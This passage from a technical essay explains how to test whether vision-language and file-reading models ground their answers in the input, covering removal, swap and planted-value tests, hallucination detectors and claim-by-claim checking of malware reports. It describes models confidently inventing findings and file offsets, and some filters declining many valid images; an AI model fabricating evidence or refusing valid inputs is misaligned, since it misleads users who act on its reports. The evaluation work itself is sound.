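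Most of these failures look different from mirages. In 40% of the failed cases, the model was off by one or got a single element wrong. A model that counts eight keys instead of nine has probably used the picture, so its answer may be grounded but incorrect. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise, which looks more like the model's prior expectations overriding the input.

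Longer reasoning did little to improve perception. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell by 42.4 percentage points on math and algorithmic questions but only 3.1 points on vision questions. Reasoning can't restore a detail the model missed in the image. In ordinary use, a model with a code tool might do better by cropping and enlarging the relevant part of the image.

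*HumanSightBench* (2026), also from November, supports the finding that perception remains a weak point. Models had consistent weaknesses on its 2,876 questions, which cover seven kinds of visual task, from reading text to tracking objects. The questions are designed to resist shortcuts through text or general knowledge, and they require short answers, which are harder to guess than one of five options.

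An answer's wording gives limited warning of a misreading. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failed cases, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The models declined to commit to anything definite in only 4% of wrong answers. Nobody labeled the correct answers for doubt, so it isn't known whether hedged answers are more likely to be wrong.

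## Testing whether the answer depends on the input

The most direct way to test whether a model used its input is to change only the input and ask again. A tester can remove the file, swap it for another, alter one fact in it or plant a random value in it. Removing the file takes a minute but provides the least evidence. The other tests take more work, and they are harder to pass by guessing.

### Removal

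A removal test sends the same request without the file, keeping the wording, answer format and model settings unchanged. The request doesn't mention that the file is gone, because GPT-5.1 scored differently in the missing-image experiments when told the image was missing. If the software normally adds a line such as "1 attachment", the test keeps that too, since it would still be there after a failed upload.

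Differences in model settings between test conditions are easy to overlook. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort with images but at medium effort without them, because at high effort it sometimes never finished. They found no significant difference between the two settings on selected datasets, but someone measuring a small effect would need to check whether the settings affect the result.

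A model may use an image differently when it writes a long answer than when it writes a short one. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) describes experiments that blocked models' access to the image once they had started answering. On counting tasks, short answers stayed accurate, but step-by-step answers got worse. The results of a removal test with one-word answers may therefore not apply to a product that writes full reports.

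The number of repeats needed depends on the question. Suppose five runs with the file all answer "ARM" and five runs without it all answer something else. There are 252 ways to choose five runs out of ten, so if the file made no difference, the chance that all five "ARM" answers would come from the runs with the file is 1 in 252. Rare inventions take more runs to detect. If a model invents an answer 10% of the time when the file is missing, 29 runs without the file give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

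If the answer stays the same without the file, the model may not have used the file, or the question may have revealed the answer. *GroundBench* (2026), a benchmark on how objects are meant to be handled, includes prompts that name the relevant part of the object. With one such prompt, a model got 13 of 19 objects right with the picture and 17 without it, so it clearly didn't need the picture. The difference doesn't show that the picture made the model less accurate, because even if only four answers changed, a shift that large in either direction would occur by chance one time in eight.

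Removing the picture can also change behavior unrelated to vision. One model in the same benchmark broke the required answer format in 113 of 114 replies with the picture and 66 of 114 without it. Under strict scoring, this could have looked like a difference in what the model saw.

Before running the test, someone should judge whether the question needs the file. In *Mirage Probes*, GPT-5-mini did this for three image benchmarks. It judged that 98% of the mirage cases from VQA-RAD needed the image, but only about half of those from MedXpertQA did. An unchanged answer is therefore much more worrying in the VQA-RAD cases.

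A model that passes by reporting the missing file has shown only that it notices when nothing is there. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models in *Seeing without Looking* with yes/no questions about whether an object was in a picture. With no picture, all seven fell to nearly chance accuracy, so they depended on having one. But they stayed well above chance in most cases when the researchers blacked out much of the picture or mixed it with noise.

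Removing the input can also produce a different kind of reply from damaging it. When Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as an answer option, Gemma3-12B chose it for 78% of very noisy pictures and Qwen3-VL-32B for 81%, but neither model chose it when there was no picture.

### Swap

A swap test replaces the file with another of the same kind. The simplest way to run one is to collect at least 20 files with known correct answers, give them all the same neutral name, such as `sample.bin`, and send each in a new session with the same prompt. Every file is then a swap for all the others. The tester scores each answer against its own file and then against a randomly chosen file from the set.

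Here is an example with invented numbers. A model answers five yes/no questions about each of 20 programs, which makes 100 answers.

| Question | The model's answers | Right for the true file | Average right for random files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a Windows program? | 20 yes | 18 | 18 |
| Is it for Intel processors? | 20 yes | 17 | 17 |
| Is it 32-bit? | 20 yes | 16 | 16 |
| Is it digitally signed? | 20 no | 14 | 14 |
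| Does it open network connections? | 4 yes, 16 no | 15 | 13 |
| Total | | 80 | 78 |

The model's answers are 80% accurate, but they are still 78% accurate when scored against files it wasn't asked about, so at most 2 points seem to come from reading the files. The whole gap comes from the last question, because the model's answer to each of the other questions was the same for every file.

Two files can have the same correct answer, so a model that answered everything correctly would score 100 against the true files and still average 69 against random ones. The largest possible gap with these 20 programs is therefore 31 points, and the model's gap was 2 points.

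A permutation test checks whether even those 2 points could be luck. If the answers didn't depend on the files, every way of pairing the 20 sets of answers with the 20 files would be equally likely. The test shuffles the pairing many times and counts how often the shuffled score is at least as high as the real one.

In this example, five of the 20 programs open network connections, and the model said "yes" for two of those five and for two others. There are 4,845 ways to place four "yes" answers among 20 programs, and 1,205 of them put at least two on the right programs. The probability of doing at least this well by chance is 1,205 ÷ 4,845, or about 25%, so the test gives no good evidence that the model read anything.

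For real data, a short program can do the shuffling:

```
import random

def score(answers, truths):
    return sum(a == t for A, T in zip(answers, truths)
                      for a, t in zip(A, T))

real = score(answers, truths)
hits = sum(score(answers, random.sample(truths, len(truths))) >= real
           for _ in range(9999))
print(real, (hits + 1) / 10000)
```

`answers` and `truths` are lists with one entry per file, and each entry is a list of five answers. The added 1 counts the real pairing as one of the 10,000.

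Testing more files helps more than repeating runs on the same files. With 100 programs and all proportions unchanged, the scores would still be 80% and 78%, but the probability of such a result by chance would fall to about 0.6%, so the gap would be real, though small.

A low probability shows that the answers carry some information about the individual files, but not that the model read their content. A model that guesses from length alone, calling large files installers and small ones drivers, will give answers that change from file to file and are often right. To rule this out, the tester can choose files of nearly equal length, or shuffle only within groups of similar length. If the gap disappears, length probably explained it. The same applies to dates, folder names and anything else the model receives with the file.

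The replacement should also be similar enough to the right input that the model might still answer. When Ahmed and colleagues trained ten open models to decline to answer from blank or wrong images, the rate of unsupported answers fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1% across 15 training runs. The remaining errors were mostly on wrong images from the same domain as the right one, so swapping a chest X-ray for a street scene is a weak test.

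But a similar replacement image may also fit the question. Ahmed and colleagues kept near-duplicates apart by grouping questions that shared an image before choosing replacements. Of the 3,000 same-domain pairs they checked from their training data, only two had a replacement image that plausibly showed what the question asked about. Responses to same-domain images were also harder for people to judge. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 of them, compared with 13 of 140 responses to blank images.

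### A targeted change

Unlike a swap, which changes thousands of things at once, a targeted change alters one fact and leaves the rest of the file alone, so the tester knows exactly how the answer should differ. In the 640-by-480 PNG, changing the width in the header to 641 means changing one byte. The tester must also recalculate the header's checksum, or the model may react to a damaged file instead of the new width. Even then, the file is inconsistent if the pixel data still describes 640 columns, so if the model will decode the picture, it's better to make a real one that is 641 pixels wide.

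The tester should keep the prompt, file name and file length the same. The tester also has to check whether the changed fact appears elsewhere in the file. A photograph's metadata may repeat its width, for example, and a model that reads the old value there hasn't ignored the file.

A few pairs are enough to show that a model's answer depends on the input, if the model gets them all right. Suppose a fact has two possible values, and the model's answer doesn't depend on which one the file contains. If the model gives the first value with probability p, it gets both versions of a file right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most one quarter. The chance of getting five independent pairs right is then at most (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. Both versions need to be tested because a model that always gives the same answer will be right about one of them.

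A second, harmless edit helps rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have changed the answer. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) measures a model's reliance on a cue as

R = Pr(wrong after a misleading edit) − Pr(wrong after a control edit).

In one of its experiments, the misleading edit pastes the name of an absent object onto the picture, while the control edit pastes the name of an object that is present. Both edits add text, so the difference in error rates comes from what the word means. With hypothetical error rates of 40% for the misleading edit and 10% for the control, R would be the difference, 30 percentage points. In a separate check on two models, placebo edits changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

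Lan and colleagues took pictures that contained the object in question and blacked out its exact shape, blacked out the whole rectangle around it, or had an image generator replace it with something unrelated. The table shows how often the models still answered that the object was there.

| Model (May 2026 test) | Unedited | Shape blacked out | Rectangle blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
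| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

Accuracy collapsed for nearly all of these models when the whole picture was missing, but when a single object was replaced, they still reported the original object in 27 to 63% of cases (last column). The rest of the scene probably suggested the answer, as a baseball field suggests a baseball glove.

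The middle columns are harder to interpret. A black patch in the exact shape of a glove still has a glove's outline, so "yes" may be a fair answer. Some replacements may also have left part of the object behind, in which case "yes" would be right. The percentages in the last column are therefore best treated as upper limits on how often the models ignored the change.

An edit can also affect a model without changing its answer. Lan and colleagues found that the edits often weakened a model's preference for "yes" without reversing it. Asking the question several times with some randomness in the model's output may reveal this, because the answer will start to vary.

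A magnetic resonance (MRI) scanner can record the same slice of a brain with different settings, called sequences, which make tissues look brighter or darker. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) takes the pixels of a tumor from one sequence and puts them into the same slice recorded with another. A real slice uses one sequence throughout, so a model can't rely on general knowledge of brain scans to find the mismatch and has to examine the tumor. The benchmark uses 125 images in each direction, so a model can't pass by always naming the same sequence. It could still pass by detecting an unnatural edge around the tumor, which a control edit with the same kind of edge would reveal.

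A test can also keep the input and change the question. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) uses 540 images, with several versions of the question for each. Some versions stay close to the wording of existing benchmarks. For the hardest version, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a new question from the image alone. A model that does worse on the new questions may have relied on familiar wording, but the new questions may also be harder. A drop in accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than a wrong answer after a controlled edit to the input.

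### A planted value

The strongest simple test is to put a random value into the file and ask the model to report it. If the value is a 32-bit number, a model that can't read the file has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of guessing it. General knowledge and familiarity with similar files don't improve those odds.

The way the tester stores the value determines which ability the test measures. The table uses the number 1,029,345,766.

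| Form | Bytes in the file | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 31 30 32 39 33 34 35 37 36 36 | Find and read a string |
| Little-endian integer | E6 91 5A 3D | Find four bytes and decode them, with the least significant byte first |
| Text in a compressed stream | Depends on the surrounding data | Decompress the stream as far as the number |

The prompt has to specify where the value is without revealing it, for example as the number after the label `BUILD_ID` or the integer at a certain position.

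A wrong answer can also show whether the model used the input. If the model answers 3,868,285,501 in the second test, it found the right bytes but read them in the opposite order. That answer is grounded but wrong, and the remedy is to state the byte order or let the model run code. If the answer is unrelated to the bytes at or near that position, the model probably invented it.

The compressed version needs an extra check because Deflate can store data without compressing it, and some programs do this when compression wouldn't save space. The number would then be readable as ordinary text. Searching the finished file for the ten digits shows whether this happened. If the model has a code tool, a correct answer shows only that the model and tool together can decompress the file, which may be all the user needs to know.

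The tester should keep the prompt, label and file name the same, and randomly generate a new value for each run. Familiar values are weaker evidence because a model is more likely to guess them. Programmers have used CAFEBABE, the replacement constant in the Mirai experiment, as a marker for decades, so a model inventing a four-byte constant would be much more likely to choose it than any particular random number. The value must also not appear in anything else the model can read, including earlier messages and, for a coding agent, the script that created the test.

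One correct answer shows that the model received those bytes in that run, but it takes more runs to show that the model receives its input reliably. Even 20 correct answers in 20 runs are compatible with a failure rate of almost 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

A correct answer is also evidence about only one place in the file. Putting different values near the beginning, middle and end can reveal whether the software cut the file short. Copying a number is much easier than understanding a program, so a model could report the `BUILD_ID` correctly and then invent what the code does. A better test for code is to compile the random number into a calculation and ask what the function returns for a given input. The model then has to read the number and follow the instructions that use it, although the result still covers only that function.

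### Comparing answers while the system is running

Most of these tests take place before anyone relies on a model, but some systems also run a removal test on each live request. Asadi and colleagues point to a heart-imaging system, which several of them helped build, that compares its answers with and without the image before replying.

O'Sullivan, Asadi and colleagues described that system in *MARCUS* (March 2026). MARCUS has separate models for electrocardiograms (ECGs), heart ultrasound and heart MRI. Another component sends each question to the right model and combines the answers. The researchers trained it all on 13.5 million images. MARCUS answered 87 to 91% of ECG questions correctly, 67 to 86% of ultrasound questions and 85 to 88% of MRI questions, depending on the hospital. On cases that combined several tests, its accuracy was 70%, compared with 22 to 28% for GPT-5 Thinking and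 Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think.

AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026), the project's public page, describes the live check. The system rephrases the question three times and checks whether the answers agree. It also asks the question without the image and flags the answer if the model is similarly confident. It then combines the agreement between phrasings and the difference the image made into a confidence score. If the score is low, the system declines to answer or adds a warning. The check takes at least four model calls per question.

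The project reports a mirage rate of 0% for MARCUS, compared with about 38% for GPT-5 Thinking, 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think and 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *MARCUS Evaluation Framework*, the project's guide to its tests, counts a mirage when the model reports an abnormal finding that the patient doesn't have, both with and without the image. The rate is the share of such cases among questions where the finding is absent. This definition is narrower than the one used for the rate of over 60% on questions sent without a picture, so the rates can't be compared.

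The same guide describes the 0% as achieved "by design". The live check withholds answers that stay similar when the image is removed, and the metric mostly counts those answers. The 0% shows that the check works, but it isn't independent evidence that the underlying models use the image. Asadi and colleagues write that, when used alone, these models have mirage rates comparable to those of the general models.

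The filter can also flag correct answers and pass wrong ones. If a patient's ECG shows atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat, and the question mentions age and palpitations that suggest it, the model may give the same correct diagnosis with and without the ECG, and the filter will flag it. If the model misreads an ECG and reports something it wouldn't have guessed from the question, the answer changes with the image and can pass. A 0% mirage rate is therefore hard to judge without knowing how many correct answers the filter withheld. Asadi and colleagues report that the filter preserved diagnostic accuracy.

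A removal test could expose a weakness in the accuracy comparison. The developers changed about half of the multiple-choice questions on ultrasound and two thirds of those on MRI so that "None of the other options" was correct. The guide's example of an ordinary question doesn't offer that option. If the option appears only when it's correct, and if the published scores include these questions, a model that learned to choose it whenever possible would get about 67% of the MRI questions right from those alone, without any images. The project's documents also give conflicting figures for how many questions the developers removed because models could answer them without the image. The guide gives 15 to 17%, while AshleyLab's page says that 60% of the questions remained.

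Live removal can also check sources other than images. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) tests systems that give a model both an image and retrieved documents. The system asks the question with and without the documents. A changed answer is the warning sign, because the model may have followed the documents instead of the image, whereas in MARCUS the warning sign is an unchanged answer.

When the documents were misleading, using the answer based on the image alone raised accuracy for every model tested. Declining to answer when the two answers disagreed also made the remaining answers more accurate, but left more questions unanswered. When the documents were right and the image was badly blurred, using the image-only answer reduced accuracy because it replaced mostly correct answers with guesses about an unreadable picture. Declining to answer left about half of the questions unanswered.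 Comparing answers at run time can reveal that two sources disagree, but choosing between them requires knowing which one is readable.

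## What the model's own signals reveal

A swap test needs a second file and a second run. It would be easier if an ordinary run showed when the model was answering without evidence from the file. Researchers have looked for signs of this in four places: the confidence a model states, the probabilities it assigns to its tokens, the variation between repeated answers, and its activations, which are the numbers its layers calculate on the way to an answer.

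Researchers usually measure such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is, for example on a scale from 0 to 10. This works with any chat product. Developers judge the replies by their calibration. If a model is 90% sure of each of a hundred answers, about 90 should be right.

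A model can be well calibrated without using the input. The model that answered "32-bit Intel" for every garbled program was perfectly calibrated because its confidence matched its accuracy.

Calibration can also worsen when the input changes form. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) describes a test that replaced images with detailed text descriptions. The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.088 to 0.254 as accuracy fell and confidence stayed high.

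In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on the steps that led to its answer. They had Qwen3-VL-4B describe an image, reason about it, answer and then rate its confidence. When they replaced the description with a different one, the confidence rating barely changed in about 40% of comparisons. For a version of the model with extra calibration training, it barely changed in 82 to 90%, although the two models required somewhat different procedures.

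The researchers also hid the model's description and reasoning from it before it rated its confidence. Confidence fell slightly as they hid more, then rose when they hid everything. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" didn't reliably lower the model's confidence. In one case, the model corrected itself repeatedly, reached a wrong answer and rated its confidence at 9 out of 10.

These experiments changed the model's written work and left the image unchanged. Yang and colleagues cite 2026 work by Du and colleagues, who found that stated confidence also responds poorly to degraded images.

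### Token probabilities

A detector can also flag a low-probability token, or a point in the answer where the model spread its probability over many alternatives. This requires access to token probabilities, which some developer interfaces return but chat products generally don't.

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on finding invented objects in image captions from six open models, with average AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.72. When the researchers replaced each image with a blank gray one but kept the original caption, both methods fell to chance or below, so they had depended on the image.

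But the model had the real image when it wrote those captions. A model that describes a missing image produces words that are probable without one, so its token probabilities may look normal. Another result from the same study supports this concern. The model also predicted some of the invented objects from the gray image, which suggests that they came from its prior. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, token probabilities were worse at detecting these objects than every detector that used internal activations, but about as good at detecting the other invented objects.

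### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when someone repeats the question. Farquhar and colleagues published the best-known study of it in *Nature* in 2024. It detects only some hallucinations, as *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The method needs only repeated calls with some randomness in the output. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out these steps:

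1. Ask the same question K times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "i386" and "32-bit Intel" count as one answer.
3. Divide the size of each group by K to get its share, pₖ.
4. Calculate the entropy of these shares, with the same formula as for bytes: −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ.

Suppose a model can't read a program and answers three questions about it ten times each.

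| Question | Answers after grouping | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Which malware family is it? | 4 Emotet, 3 Qakbot, 2 Remcos, 1 Formbook | 1.85 bits |
| Which processor does it need? | 9 32-bit Intel, 1 64-bit Intel | 0.47 bits |
| What is the file format? | 10 Windows program | 0 bits |

For the first question, semantic entropy is −(0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.85 bits. This gives a warning because the invented family names vary widely. Semantic entropy gives little or no warning about the other two answers, because the prior strongly favors one choice. A model that had read the file correctly would also give the same answer ten times.

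Lowering the sampling temperature makes the problem worse. A temperature of 0.5, a common setting in these tests, squares each token's probability and rescales the results to sum to one. If each answer is a single token, a prior of 90%, 9% and 1% becomes about 99%, 1% and almost zero. The chance that ten answers all match the most likely one rises from 35% to 90%.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this weakness on trivia and science questions. The study separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples from errors that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. The low scores on repeated errors follow almost entirely from how the researchers selected them, since answers that all agree have an entropy of zero.

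The same study found that token probabilities also did worse on the repeated errors, with AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.63, compared with 0.65 to 0.86 on the varying ones. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but as many repeated errors or slightly more, so semantic entropy may miss a larger share of the errors that better models make.

Asking a second model can help. When Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave a wrong answer, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake in only 9.6% of cases. But two models that can't read a file may share a prior about it and both answer "Windows program".

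Semantic entropy can also fall as a model keeps inventing claims in a long answer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared the first claim in a run of invented claims with those that directly followed it. In four small Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower on the later claims, which were nearly four times as common as the first ones. When a model describes a missing scan in detail, the warning could therefore be clearest at the first invented finding.

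### Tests on blank and wrong images

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) and a 2026 study by Ahmed and colleagues tested these detectors directly on blank and mismatched images. The table shows AUROCs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Detector | What it needs | Miah and colleagues, June | Ahmed and colleagues, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency across rephrased questions | Several calls | 0.550 | 0.565 |
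| Semantic entropy | About ten calls | 0.606 | 0.604 |
| Asking whether the image fits the question | One call | 0.824 | Not given |
| Probe on activations before the answer | Model internals | 0.813 to 0.903 | 0.853 to 0.868 |
| SigLIP, a separate image–text matching model | The image and question | 0.870 | 0.921 |

Semantic entropy did only slightly better than guessing. Correct replies may explain some of this weak performance, because a model that correctly reports a blank image ten times also has zero entropy. The two studies share three authors, ten subject areas and a model, so they aren't independent. They also used somewhat different sets of images, so small differences between the columns mean little.

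In the June study, the probe scored 0.903 at the best layer but 0.813 at a layer the researchers hadn't tuned for. A user would need labeled examples to find a good layer in each new model.

### Attention is a poor guide

Attention determines how much each earlier token, including image tokens, influences the next one. If attention to the image is low when a model names an object, the model may have hallucinated that object. Measuring attention requires access to the model's internals, as does reading the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

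Chen and colleagues tested two attention-based detectors. SVAR adds up a word's attention to the image, and PAS adds up its attention to the caption so far. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, their AUROCs were 0.81 and 0.83. But a word's position in the caption alone also scored 0.83, because models tend to invent more objects toward the end.

Both attention detectors did almost as well when a gray image replaced the real one, which suggested that they were using the same shortcut. When the prompt asked for the smallest and least obvious objects first, invented objects appeared earlier in the caption and both detectors performed at close to chance. How much the detectors depended on position varied between models, and some responded to both position and the image.

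Miah and colleagues measured attention per image token in Gemma3-4B. It averaged 0.223 for matching images, 0.155 for unrelated ones and 0.105 for blank ones. But it was highest, at 0.277, when they supplied a real image with no question. They concluded that attention was useful for diagnosis but unreliable as a detector, because a model can attend to an image unrelated to the question.

Other activations can contain information that the answer doesn't use. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) uses photographs with an essential part removed, such as a kettle without its spout. A linear probe on Qwen3-VL-8B separated edited from original photographs with scores of 0.89 to 0.94, while the model's immediate answers scored 0.82. After reasoning, the model answered correctly for only 29% of the edited photographs. The probe could have detected traces of the editing, so its higher score doesn't necessarily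 mean the model recognized the missing part.

### Mirage Probes

*Mirage Probes*, published in June 2026, is the most detailed attempt to detect mirages from a model's activations. It tests whether those activations show that the model is ignoring an image it has received.

The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rephrase questions from image benchmarks four times each without changing their meaning. Each model answered every version with and without the image. The researchers labeled an answer mirage-like if removing the image left the answer the same and its wording similar. They labeled it non-mirage-like if, without the image, the model expressed uncertainty or said it couldn't answer. They discarded ambiguous cases.

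A slight change in wording sometimes changed the label. The researchers paired such cases so that a probe could not succeed just by recognizing the topic. Both cases in a pair had the same image and nearly the same question. They trained probes on two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, and dropped a third, GLM-4.6-flash, because too few of its responses acknowledged that an image was missing.

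The baseline is a simple classifier, Naive Bayes, trained on the words of the responses. The table compares it with linear probes on the residual stream, the running state that each layer of the network updates. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model and benchmark | Words only | Activations with the image | Difference between activations with and without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, VQA-RAD | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
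| Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| Ovis, MedXpertQA | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Ovis, all three | 64.9% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |
| Qwen, all three | 52.2% | 61.2% | 77.4% |

Linear probes also found the signal in the other parts of the language network that the researchers examined, scoring 60 to 76% on feed-forward outputs and 64 to 81% on attention outputs, including those of individual heads. More complex probes did little better on the paired data, which suggests that a linear direction captures most of the signal.

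The middle column is the fairest test, and it shows a modest signal. The text baseline was weaker, but it still did better than guessing for Ovis. With Ovis on MedXpertQA, it beat the probe on the feed-forward outputs, 66.7% to 63.3%, although the paper claims that the probes always did better. That comparison had only 18 training examples. The attention figures are probably too high, because the researchers reported the best result from many attention outputs on test sets of at most 100 examples.

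The much stronger results in the last column come from probes that had a large advantage. The label came from comparing the responses with and without the image, and these probes compared activations from the same two runs. If the model responded "I can't see an image" in the run without one, that difference would probably show up in the activations too. Someone who has both responses could compare them directly, without a probe.

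In a more practical test, Ahmed and colleagues adapted the method's released code to detect blank and wrong images on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and it reached an AUROC of 0.897. Using it to block answers cut the rate of unsupported answers from 74.1% to 13.1%, but raised the share of valid images the system declined from 8.8% to 26.8%.

### One failure or two?

*Mirage Probes* argues that mirages come from two different failures, which it calls textual bias and spurious images. In textual bias, the model answers from the wording of the question and ignores the image. With a spurious image, the model forms an internal representation of visual content that isn't there and answers from that. Removing revealing clues from the questions would help with textual bias but not with spurious images.

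Their evidence comes mainly from differences between benchmarks. They measured how much a question's text helps a model find the correct answer a*:

PHI = log p(a* | question) − log p(a* | "What is the answer?").

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. So on VQA-RAD, the questions made the correct answer less likely on average, but the model still produced mirages. Those mirages were usually the easiest to detect from activations, which could mean they share a single cause.

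A more direct test didn't support the idea that the two failures leave different traces. If they did, training a probe only on questions that need the image should improve its accuracy, but accuracy stayed between 58% and 61% whichever kind of question the researchers used for training and testing. The researchers suggest that a model may find clues in a question that people would miss.

They also found no signal in the vision encoder, but that isn't evidence against spurious images. In a typical vision-language model, the encoder processes the image without the question, so its output would be the same for both halves of a pair. The researchers present the two failures as a hypothesis. Testing it would require changing the suspected internal representations and checking whether one kind of mirage disappears while the other remains.

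### Adapting the method to bytes

None of these experiments used hex dumps or machine code. Adapting *Mirage Probes* would require an open model that sometimes admits it can't read a dump, because the probe needs examples of both behaviors. The researchers could keep the bytes fixed and rephrase the question, as before.

The labels would need to improve. A researcher can change a fact in a file or plant a random value, then label each answer by whether it changes to match. The replacement dump should be the same length as the original, since deleting thousands of tokens would change the activations for reasons unrelated to whether the model read the data.

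The text baseline should include the dump as well as the response. If every unreadable example were encrypted, a probe could succeed by detecting noise, which an entropy calculation does with less computation. The test files should also come from formats that weren't in the training data. Otherwise, the probe might learn that the model usually reads PNG headers correctly and fails on ZIP archives, without detecting whether the model read a particular file.

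### What a user of a closed model can use

A user of a closed model can't read its activations or attention, so the most useful signal left is the model's reply when asked directly whether the input supports an answer. Miah and colleagues asked models to classify each image as related, unrelated or blank, and also to answer the question. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly accepted about 15% of the unrelated or blank images, GPT-5.4 about 24%, and Gemma3-4B, a small open model, about 81%.

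The prompt also needs testing on valid inputs. When Ahmed and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B judge the image before answering, it gave almost no unsupported answers but declined to answer for 71% of valid images. In the June study, which used a different prompt, the same model could have rejected at most about 31% of valid images.

Repeating the question five or ten times also helps when the answer could take many values, such as a serial number or a malware family. If the answers disagree, the user should discard them or check them against the file. If they agree, a swap test can help show whether the answer comes from the file or from the model's prior. Low token probabilities, where available, are also a warning, but high ones don't show that the model read the file.

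A user who has the image can also run a separate matching model such as SigLIP, regardless of which model writes the answer. In the October test, SigLIP's AUROC was 0.99 for blank images but 0.81 for wrong images from the same subject area. SigLIP compares pictures with text, so it can't check a model's reading of a hex dump.

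## Tracing each claim back to the bytes

A swap test or a confidence score applies to a whole answer, but a report on a program may contain dozens of claims, some read from the file and others invented. Anyone acting on a claim needs to know which kind it is. *LCC-LLM* (2026), which describes a system for analyzing malware with language models, lists unsupported indicators, invented threats and incomplete code evidence among the problems of such reports. A reviewer can find these problems by checking each claim against the file.

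### The procedure

1. Split the report into single claims. "It records keystrokes and sends them to a server" is two claims, because a program could do the first without the second.
2. Require a location for each claim, such as an offset in the file, an exact string, an address in the code or the output of a named tool.
3. Extract that evidence again with a conventional tool, without the model's help.
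4. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim.

*Is "Knowing It's Malicious Enough?"* (2025) offers a useful model for the first step. To compare language models' malware reports with experts' reports, it converts both into the same structure, in which each claimed behavior needs individual pieces of evidence, each linked to a specific unit of code. It also uses a fixed vocabulary of 16 actions, 20 assets and 13 targets, built from the expert reports. A reviewer can apply the same idea without the vocabulary. For example, the claim "It steals data" becomes checkable once the report names the action, the data and where the data goes.

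The third step works best with a different tool from the one the model used, since extractors make mistakes too.

### A report with five claims

Suppose a model writes a report on `sample.bin`, an invented file of 19,456 bytes. The table lists the report's five claims and what a reviewer finds for each.

| Claim | Evidence cited | What the reviewer finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a 64-bit ELF program for x86-64 processors | First 20 bytes | The bytes are there and have that meaning | Keep |
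| It contacts a server at 203.0.113.45 | String at offset 0x5A10 | The file ends before that offset | Remove |
| It records keystrokes | String `keylog_start` at offset 0x3120 | The string is there, but no code seems to use it | Reduce to "contains this text" |
| It deletes the user's files, as two tools confirm | `strings` lists `wipe_all` at offset 0x3140, and Ghidra lists it at address 0x403140 | Both tools found the same bytes | Reduce to "contains this text" |
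| Its author works alone | None | Nothing in the file could settle this | Remove or mark as opinion |

Four of the five claims cite a precise location, but only one survives as written. Most of the checks need just a few standard Unix commands:

```
wc -c sample.bin
xxd -l 20 sample.bin
xxd -s 0x3120 -l 48 sample.bin
strings -a -t x sample.bin | grep -F 203.0.113.45
```

The first command prints the file's length. The next two print hex dumps, and the last searches the file's readable text for the server address.

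The first dump begins 7F 45 4C 46 02. The first four bytes are the magic number of ELF, the usual format for Linux programs, and 02 means 64-bit. The two bytes at offset 0x12 are 3E 00. Read with the least significant byte first, they are 62 in decimal, the code for x86-64.

The offset 0x5A10 is 23,056 in decimal, which is 3,600 bytes past the end of the file. The text search finds nothing either, so the citation is invented. The program might still contact a server, since it could store the address as the four bytes CB 00 71 2D or decrypt it while running. By default, the `strings` command also misses text stored with two bytes per character, which is common in Windows programs, so a reviewer should search for that form before calling a string invented.

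The two locations for `wipe_all` differ because 0x3140 is its position in the file and 0x403140 is its address in memory. In the section that contains it, each memory address is the file offset plus 0x400000, so both numbers refer to the same place.

The reviewer also has to correct the report's summary if it still describes the program as "a keylogger that wipes files", because most readers will never see the corrections below it.

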